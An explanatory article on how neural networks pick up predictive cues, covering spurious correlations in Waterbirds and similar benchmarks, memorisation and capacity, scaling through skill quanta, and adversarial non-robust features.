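# How neural networks use predictive cues in their training data: capacity, shortcuts and interpretability

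## What are cues, shortcuts and capacity?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible answer. Engineers supply examples with the right answers, or labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the labels. How well the network then handles new inputs depends on which regularities it has learned from the examples. These may not be the ones the engineers intended. For example, a network that classifies bird photographs almost without error may be relying largely on the background.

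### Training as the lowering of average loss

The quantity that training lowers is the loss, a number for how bad a prediction is. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer: a prediction of 0.8 for the right answer costs 0.32 bits. A prediction of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one of 0.01 costs 6.6. Training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the n examples:

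θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. Risk is the expected loss over all the data the source could produce. Nobody can compute that, so training minimises the average loss over a finite sample instead. Fresh examples from the same source are in-distribution, and examples from a different source are out-of-distribution. A low average loss on the training sample is at best evidence about the loss on in-distribution examples.

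The formula contains inputs, labels and a loss, but it doesn't specify how to get from an input to its label. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a network in training receives pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Any property of the input that helps to predict the right answer in the training data can therefore lower the average loss, and such a property is called a cue. (Many papers say "signal" or "feature", but "feature" can also mean a unit or direction inside the network that responds to a property of the input.) Cues differ in predictivity, which is how reliably they indicate the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines predictivity, for a task with two classes, as the probability that the best guess from the cue alone is right.

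### The Waterbirds images

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of bird pictures in which they knew exactly how well one cue, the background, predicts the label. They cut the birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups by bird type and background, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group.

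| Group | Training pictures | Share | Right answer from the background alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | no |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | no |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | yes |

The shape of the bird is a core cue because it defines the task and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a spurious cue. Its predictivity is 95% in these pictures, but no better than chance in a collection where half the birds of each kind stand on land. The survey defines a cue as spurious if it is irrelevant to the task as people intend it, so even a cue that predicts perfectly can be spurious. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core cue and the bird would be spurious. Some spurious cues come from the world, because ducks do spend their time on water. Others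 come from how people gathered the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature.

We can calculate how much the background can reduce the loss from the group sizes alone. A predictor that ignores the image and always assigns landbirds a probability of 77%, their overall share, has an average loss of 0.78 bits. A predictor that uses only the background, and assigns the correct proportions for land and for water, has an average loss of 0.24 bits. To reduce the loss further, a network has to use information from the bird or memorize the exceptions one by one.

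### Average error and worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, on these pictures by empirical risk minimisation. Its average accuracy on new test pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst was only 60.0%. The error rate on that subgroup, called the worst-group error, was therefore 40%.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on how the average weights the groups. The researchers weight each group by its share of the training pictures, so waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the average. A network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) repeats the plain training and reports 98.1% accuracy with the groups weighted by their training proportions, 88.1% with the four groups weighted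 equally, and 70.7% for the worst group. The worst-group figure is ten points above the one from 2019, so single numbers on this benchmark deserve some caution, but the gap is far larger than the difference between the two studies.

Worst-group accuracy is useful even when the worst group is rare. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, even on a collection made up entirely of ducks resting in a wood. This guarantee does not cover examples outside the four groups, such as a gull on a car park, and someone has to define the groups before anyone can compute worst-group accuracy.

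The other standard test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour (blond or dark), and gender is a spurious cue because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Plain training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

Text datasets have the same problem. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, words such as "never" and "nothing" appear disproportionately often in the contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on it that reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Researchers still use the image datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on both, and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

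### Capacity and memorisation

The ResNet50 classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Capacity is how much a network can fit or store, and researchers measure it by counting parameters or by estimating how many bits a network can memorise. A ResNet50 has more than 20 million parameters, and this one was trained on 4,795 pictures. A network large enough to fit every training example without error is called overparameterised.

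If a network classifies 100% of a group's training pictures correctly but only 60% of new pictures from the same group, it must have memorised some of the training pictures. That is, it stored those examples instead of learning a pattern that works for others. If it had relied on the bird's shape throughout, and recognised that shape well, it should have been about as accurate on the new pictures as on the training pictures.

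After one pass through the data in the same training run, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so the network was behaving much like that rule. Between the first pass and the 300th, average accuracy rose by less than four percentage points, while worst-group accuracy rose by more than fifty. The network learned to use the background first, which fits simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions of the input.

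A network with enough capacity can also fit every training example with near certainty. Its loss is then close to zero on the rare groups as well as the common ones, whether it classifies by the bird, by the background plus memorized exceptions, or by some mix of the two, so we can no longer tell which of these it does from its performance on the training data.

### Shortcuts

The usual name for the unwanted outcome, a "shortcut", comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks, where the test data resemble the training data, but fails under more challenging conditions. It reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules.

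Their toy task is to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Most conceivable rules fail on these pictures. For example, "star if there is a white pixel" is useless because both kinds of picture contain white pixels. Some rules fit the training set but nothing else, such as a lookup table of the training pictures, and a test on new pictures from the same source shows that they overfit. But at least three rules pass that in-distribution test as well. One uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. More pictures from the same source can't distinguish these three rules, so the test pictures have to break the pattern. The pixel count fails when sizes are random and the location rule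 fails when positions are random, but the intended rule, which uses shape, works in both cases.

When the researchers trained a simple three-layer network on this task, it learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures of the familiar kind, but no better than chance when location no longer predicted the answer. The rule worked on the training data, and no network could have inferred from those pictures that people cared about shape. How easy a rule is to learn also depends partly on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small detectors everywhere in the picture.

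The same distinction applies to the Waterbirds pictures. Memorizing the exceptions helps only on the training set. Relying on the background still gives 95% accuracy on an in-distribution test, and relying on the bird itself still works when the backgrounds change. A real network can mix all three strategies.

It helps to use "spurious cue" for the data and "shortcut" for the trained model, because a dataset can contain many spurious cues that a given network does not rely on. Hermann and colleagues observe that the literature uses the two terms largely as synonyms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same distinction we do here, using "shortcut" once a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation.

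### Clever Hans

Many papers call the same thing a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited Hans in the early 1900s, and the horse answered questions by tapping a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was right 50 times out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only twice in 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Pfungst concluded that the horse took this relaxation as the signal to stop.

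Hans and a network with a shortcut both succeed as long as the cue is there, and success alone is not enough to tell how they do it. Hans's cue came from a person in the room who knew the answer, and blinkers removed it. The water behind a duck, however, is part of the picture and a real regularity of the data, so removing it requires different pictures. Hans also had nothing to fall back on, whereas the ResNet50 was still right 60% of the time in its worst group. A pure background rule would have scored zero there, so the network had also learned something about birds. The evidence can be better for networks, too. Pfungst's critics complain that he never got Hans to answer wrongly by giving him false signals on purpose. Researchers routinely run that experiment on networks by pasting the same bird onto the other background and checking whether the answer changes.

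### Everything predictive, or only the easiest cue?

Two well-known claims about trained networks conflict. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, hold that classifiers "tend to use any available signal", including patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears, like anything else in the picture, affects the loss only to the extent that it helps predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) supports the strong reading of that conclusion with experiments in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simplest cue alone, and scrambling all the others did not harm their predictions.

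The two claims differ partly because the first concerns what lowers the loss and the second concerns what training happens to find. That can't fully explain the disagreement, since both camps trained networks and looked at what they used. The ResNet50 on Waterbirds fits neither description well, because it relied on the background but still recognized some of the birds. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar mixture when the simple cue predicts the label only for some subgroups, with the more complex cues keeping part of their influence. More recently, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) have argued in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the outcome depends on the amount of data. Simple shortcuts win while data are scarce, and complex cues take over once they reduce the loss enough to justify the more complicated rule. If that is right,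 two quantities matter for every cue, how much it lowers the loss and how hard it is to extract, and the first is easier to calculate.

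## Why does training reward weak and rare cues?

Suppose that a network already uses some cues X to predict a label Y. Its average loss on fresh in-distribution data then has two parts:

average loss = H(Y | X) + D

The first part, H(Y | X), is the conditional entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the label remains on average once we know X. The second part, D, is the cost of stating wrong probabilities. It is zero if the network gives every answer its true probability given X, and positive otherwise. The lowest loss that any network can reach with these cues is therefore H(Y | X). With a new cue Z it is H(Y | X, Z), and the new cue lowers it by

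H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X)

This difference is the conditional mutual information, the information about the label Y that Z adds beyond X. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Z doesn't help predict Y once we know X. So any cue that adds information, however weak, can lower the loss.

How much a cue can reduce a network's loss depends on which cues the network already uses. In the Waterbirds pictures, the background alone reduces the lowest achievable loss from 0.78 to 0.24 bits. Once a network uses the background, everything else in the picture, including the bird, can reduce the loss by at most the remaining 0.24 bits. In a network that ignored the background, the bird's shape could reduce the loss by up to 0.78 bits.

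A weak cue can lower the loss without improving accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally common, a strong cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, a weak cue agrees 55% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The best guess follows the strong cue even when the two disagree, so adding the weak cue leaves accuracy at 95%. The loss still falls by 0.0014 bits, because the guess can be given a slightly higher probability when the cues agree and a slightly lower one when they disagree.

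All of this assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, useless cues can agree with the labels by chance, and using them also lowers the training loss. With 100 examples and two equally common labels, nearly one useless binary cue in five agrees with the label at least 55% of the time. A weak cue therefore needs a certain number of examples before using it can be expected to improve predictions on new data.

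### Adding up weak cues

On its own, a cue that agrees with the label 55% of the time is worth 0.0072 bits out of the 1 bit needed to settle a choice between two equally common classes:

1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 = 0.0072

Now suppose there are many such cues and they are independent given the label, meaning that once we know the label, we can't use an error in one cue to predict errors in the others. The best way to combine equally reliable cues is then by majority vote. Of 100 cues, 55 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when the number of right votes is at least one standard deviation below average, which happens about 16% of the time. Of 1,000 cues, 550 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is wrong only when the number of right votes is more than three standard deviations below average.

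The table gives the accuracy of the vote, counting a tie as half right. The last column approximates this accuracy for cues whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 with one another.

| Number of cues | Vote is right, independent errors | Vote is right, errors correlated at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 83% |

The total information grows more slowly than the number of cues, even when their errors are independent. One cue supplies 0.0072 bits, but 100 cues together supply only about 0.49 bits, not 0.72, because each new cue partly repeats information the others already provide.

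Real cues are often not independent. Ripples, reflections and a blue tint in a bird picture may all come from the same lake. An exact copy of a cue that the network already uses adds nothing. When cues partly overlap, a rule of thumb is that n cues whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.01, no number of cues is equivalent to more than 100 independent ones, and the vote's accuracy never gets much above 84%. The 99.9% in the table therefore depends far more on independence than on the strength of the individual cues.

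Cues can also be more informative together than separately. If the label is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, either bit alone predicts the label no better than chance, and its mutual information with the label is zero. But once the first bit is known, the second provides one full bit of information about the label. A network that evaluated cues one at a time would discard both. Problems of this kind, called parity problems, are a standard test of how networks learn.

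### Patterns that appear only once

A cue can also contribute little because it is rare. If a pattern determines the label but occurs in only one example in 10,000, it can lower the average loss by only a ten-thousandth of the amount it lowers the loss on the examples that contain it. By the formula above, a network should still use it. But in a dataset of 10,000 examples the pattern appears about once, and one example is not enough to show whether the pattern reliably predicts the label.

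Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner should memorise such examples anyway. Feldman observes that a class is a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail, with a few common ones and many rare ones. Feldman assumes that a learner often cannot predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it.

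In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of them have a true frequency of around 1/n, and Feldman calls these atypical. If the learner memorises the label of the one example from an atypical subpopulation, it will classify the rest of that subpopulation correctly, which improves its accuracy by about 1/n. Others are outliers, so rare that they will probably never appear again, and memorising their labels improves accuracy by almost nothing. But a single example looks the same in both cases. A learner that doesn't memorise outliers will also miss the atypical subpopulations, which together make up a substantial share of the data in a long-tailed distribution. It therefore has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

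The theorem puts a price on each single example that a learner gets wrong:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. The proof assumes that labels carry no information about frequencies. The learner's best estimate of the frequency of a subpopulation it has seen once is therefore τ₁, whatever labels it has seen, and a mistake on that single example raises its expected error on new data by τ₁.

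Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting rare examples when subpopulations follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. With two classes, a learner that guesses at random on them has an error 4 points above the optimum of 8.5%.

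A simpler case shows how much of the memorisation is wasted. Suppose that half of the data comes from n/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n². When n is large, only about 27% of the subpopulations that appear once have the higher frequency. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the other 73% with almost no loss of accuracy. Without that information, it has to memorise every subpopulation that appears once.

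The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If the label on the only example from a subpopulation is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should store it, even though some of the labels it stores this way will be wrong. Not storing it increases the expected error by τ₁ times the margin of probability. When a subpopulation has many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label from the others, so memorising it is unnecessary and may do harm.

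The theorem depends on the long tail. Feldman proves that ignoring examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation adds almost no error if every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, with none having a frequency near 1/n. The theorem also treats each subpopulation as a single point. To apply it to real images, Feldman has to assume that storing one example changes the predictions on others from the same subpopulation. This clearly holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest known example, and Feldman considers it likely for neural networks but does not prove it.

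The experimental evidence mostly supports the theory. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on the full dataset but would probably get it wrong after training without that one example. Averaged over datasets, the difference in accuracy between these two cases equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example and so prevents memorisation. Feldman cites a private method that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8%. The noise that private methods add could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the examples that private models get wrong are mostly outliers or atypical ones, as the theory predicts.

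Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested this more directly. They found many pairs of similar-looking training and test pictures in which removing the training picture sharply reduced accuracy on the test picture but had no significant effect on other test pictures. An earlier experiment by Devansh Arpit and colleagues seems to conflict with this result, because some techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they were still memorising.

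### Skills in order of frequency

Feldman's account explains why a network gains from storing single examples, but large language models also improve at skills that no single example could teach, such as arithmetic. Their average loss falls smoothly as a power law, in proportion to a fixed negative power of the number of parameters or training examples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive this curve from a long tail of rarely needed skills.

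They call an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, and make three assumptions. A network has either learned a given quantum or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which prediction requires the k-th quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1). If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that require it, the loss still to be removed after learning the first n is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

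Lₙ − L∞ ∝ Σ over k > n of k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

So the loss falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power law in network size, with exponent α. If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for dataset size is α/(α + 1).

The first test used 500 artificial parity tasks, whose frequencies the researchers set to follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input identified one task and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. As networks or training sets grew, the networks mastered individual tasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it isn't evidence that language has the same structure,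 because the researchers built that structure into the data.

The language experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available models, and measured the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of test text. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The fit excluded the seventh and largest model, which did not follow the curve. An exponent this low implies a very long tail of quanta. To halve the reducible part of the loss, a model would need more than 4,000 times as many. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size on some individual tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this gradual improvement only by assuming that these predictions draw on several quanta.

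Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta themselves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the parameters, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that the sizes of such groups fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They count this as rough agreement, but it is a weak test because the loss depends on how far the exponent's magnitude exceeds 1, and the measured excess of 0.24 is about three times the predicted 0.08.

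Other theories predict power laws without discrete skills. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derive one from the difficulty of approximating a function over data of many dimensions, and Blake Bordelon and colleagues derive one from a sum over smooth components of the error. The closest alternative, by Marcus Hutter, also has discrete items with long-tailed frequencies, but its learner picks up each item the first time it appears. Observing a power law in the average loss is not enough to distinguish these theories, since they all predict one. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation for language models, and that treating skills as independent is unrealistic.

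Later work has mainly revised ideas about the order of learning. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network began to improve rapidly on it just after mastering the common one, which they call the domino effect. The cause seems to be the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In a simplified model of two skills, learning time under plain gradient descent was inversely proportional to frequency. Under a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the common skill was learned until its gradient had almost vanished, and then the rare skill was learned at full speed. Adam, a widely used optimiser,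 fell in between. Rarity may therefore slow learning less in practice than a rare cue's small share of the loss suggests.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a learning time that depends on difficulty as well as frequency. It is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require a skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. In an experiment with 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, frequency largely determined the order in which networks learned them, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When some tasks built on the answers to simpler ones, the order depended on how much more common these composite tasks were. Networks learned the simpler tasks first if the composite tasks were only slightly more common. If the composite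 tasks were five times as common, networks mostly learned them first, apparently by a direct route that did not reuse the simpler answers. These results come from artificial tasks and a small model that converts numerals into English number names, so it is uncertain how far they apply to large language models.

### How much a network can store

Storing exceptions and rare skills takes capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much capacity ordinary image networks have. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one, so the labels could only be memorized. A network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, though it scored 9.8% on test pictures, about what guessing would give. When trained on the real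 labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.8% on the test pictures.

The researchers found that networks could also fit pictures of pure noise, and that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks were learning the real pattern in the remaining labels while memorising the random ones.

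This result undermined the usual explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that they can represent only fairly simple rules or that training penalises complexity. Networks limited to simple rules could not have fitted random labels, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks generalised quite well on real labels even without the penalties. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes these two observations as the starting point of the puzzle.

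Random labels also give a first estimate of capacity in bits. Each random label among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits for each of the network's 1.65 million parameters. This is only a lower limit, because the network fitted all the labels and might have stored more. At 0.1 bits per parameter, the ResNet50 in the Waterbirds experiment could store about 2 million bits, while the labels of all 4,795 training pictures take fewer than 5,000.

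To find the upper limit of a network's capacity, we have to keep adding random data until it can store no more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tested small language models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained 704 bits. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to encode the data. The total rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model of 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits because training may not find the best way to store data. An earlier estimate for language models, based on stored facts, was about 2 bits per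 parameter.

If the figure holds for much larger models, it limits how much they can memorise. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text is about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Unlike the ResNet50, such a model cannot memorise all its exceptions, and a cue that helps on many examples saves far more bits than storing a single example does.

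Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same method and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks were much smaller, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and one random label, and only the label counted towards the total. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the gap, although no experiment has varied them one at a time:

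- **Scoring.** To recall a label, a network has to tell thousands of random inputs apart, and Song and Ye's measure gives no credit for the parameters that do this. Morris and colleagues scored the whole sequence.
- **Penalties.** Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both can get in the way of memorisation. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one network that could fit random labels failed to do so with weight decay turned on.
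- **Training time.** Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps. Song and Ye's longest runs came to about 95,000 steps, on smaller batches of examples.

Numerical precision cannot be the reason. Song and Ye used 32-bit numbers, and when Morris and colleagues switched from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Size alone probably isn't the reason either, because the smallest model Morris and colleagues tested, with 80,000 parameters, stored more per parameter than the average across their models. Bits per parameter is therefore best understood as depending on the network, its training procedure and the kind of data it stores.

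The two studies also differ on when networks stop memorising. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to improve on new text. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Small networks learned the general rule without first memorising the examples, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise them. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later. In their account, the outcome depends on whether memorisation or generalisation is faster, and memorisation speeds up more as networks grow.

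## Do networks use cues that people cannot see?

Even a weak cue can lower the loss, whether or not people can see it. The most direct evidence that networks use invisible cues comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too little for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

### Training on imperceptible changes

Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions, for instance as a side effect of the very large number of pixels, or of chance patterns in the training sample. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the small changes reverse patterns that really do predict the class. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function f of the picture x useful if it correlates with the label:

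E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

They call it robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards usefulness only, so it gives a network no reason to avoid non-robust features.

To find out whether these patterns alone are enough to classify pictures, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label:

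1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different class as the target, say "cat".
2. They used a normally trained network to compute how each pixel should change to make "cat" more probable. They then adjusted the pixels in that direction while keeping the total change below a small limit.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal pictures with the right labels.

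In one version, they chose each target class at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". The visible content then predicted the training label, but a network that relied on it would call every normal dog a cat and score close to zero on the test. The table gives the accuracy on normal test pictures for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Guessing would give about 10% and 11%, respectively.

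| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test pictures were unaltered, so whatever the new networks had learned from the altered pictures must also occur in normal ones. This is the main reason to think that the alterations exploit real regularities in the data and not just quirks of the network used to make the alterations.

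One objection is that the changes might add a trace of visible evidence for the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage can't explain the result for fixed wrong classes, because there the visible content is much stronger evidence for the wrong answer than any leak could be for the right one.

A second objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal pictures. So some adversarial examples do not depend on predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of the vulnerability. They also found that the better an architecture learned from the altered pictures, the more often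 adversarial examples made for the original network fooled it, as we would expect if different networks learn similar non-robust features.

### Fragments of visible patterns

The experiment does not show what the patterns are. They could be artefacts unrelated to the object, or small parts of things that people do see, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested the second possibility in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks on relabelled pictures of the kind just described, so that the networks learned only non-robust features. They then made test pictures that contained only robust patterns, adjusting an unrelated picture until a network trained to resist adversarial changes responded to it as it did to the original test picture.

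If non-robust features were independent artefacts, the first group of networks should have done no better than chance on these pictures. They scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10 and 24–31% on the nine-class ImageNet task. The controls for leakage, networks trained with fixed wrong classes, scored 11–14% and 22–24%. The ImageNet result is fairly convincing, since even the control was right twice as often as chance, but the CIFAR-10 control was barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

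The same networks did better on normal test pictures, scoring 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on ImageNet when trained with random targets. Fragments of visible patterns therefore seem to explain some of what the networks learned, but perhaps not all of it. Ilyas and colleagues got much higher CIFAR-10 scores from the same kind of training, 63.3% rather than 46.8% with random targets and 43.7% rather than 21.9% with fixed ones. The effect appeared in both studies, but its size clearly depends on details of the training.

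### Are non-robust features useful in general?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that all of this evidence comes from training with labels. They also tried three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match different altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal representation and measured how well it named the objects.

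One study compared training methods on normal pictures, on pictures reduced to robust patterns, and on pictures reduced to the non-robust patterns that a normally trained classifier responds to. It then divided each method's accuracy with the reduced pictures by its accuracy with normal ones. On CIFAR-10, robust patterns kept at least 79% of the accuracy under every method, while non-robust patterns kept only 31% under the method that suited them worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust patterns kept 65% of the accuracy in training with labels but only 14% with diffusion, where robust patterns kept 86%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

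Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than "real" features. Much of this disagreement is about what "useful" should mean. Ilyas and colleagues meant that a pattern correlates with the label, whereas Li and colleagues require it to support good representations under several training methods, including ones that don't use labels. A pattern can easily meet the first standard and fail the second, because filling in a missing patch requires different information from naming an object. The 2023 results are therefore evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable network would pick up the same non-robust features, but they don't show that classifiers ignore these features.

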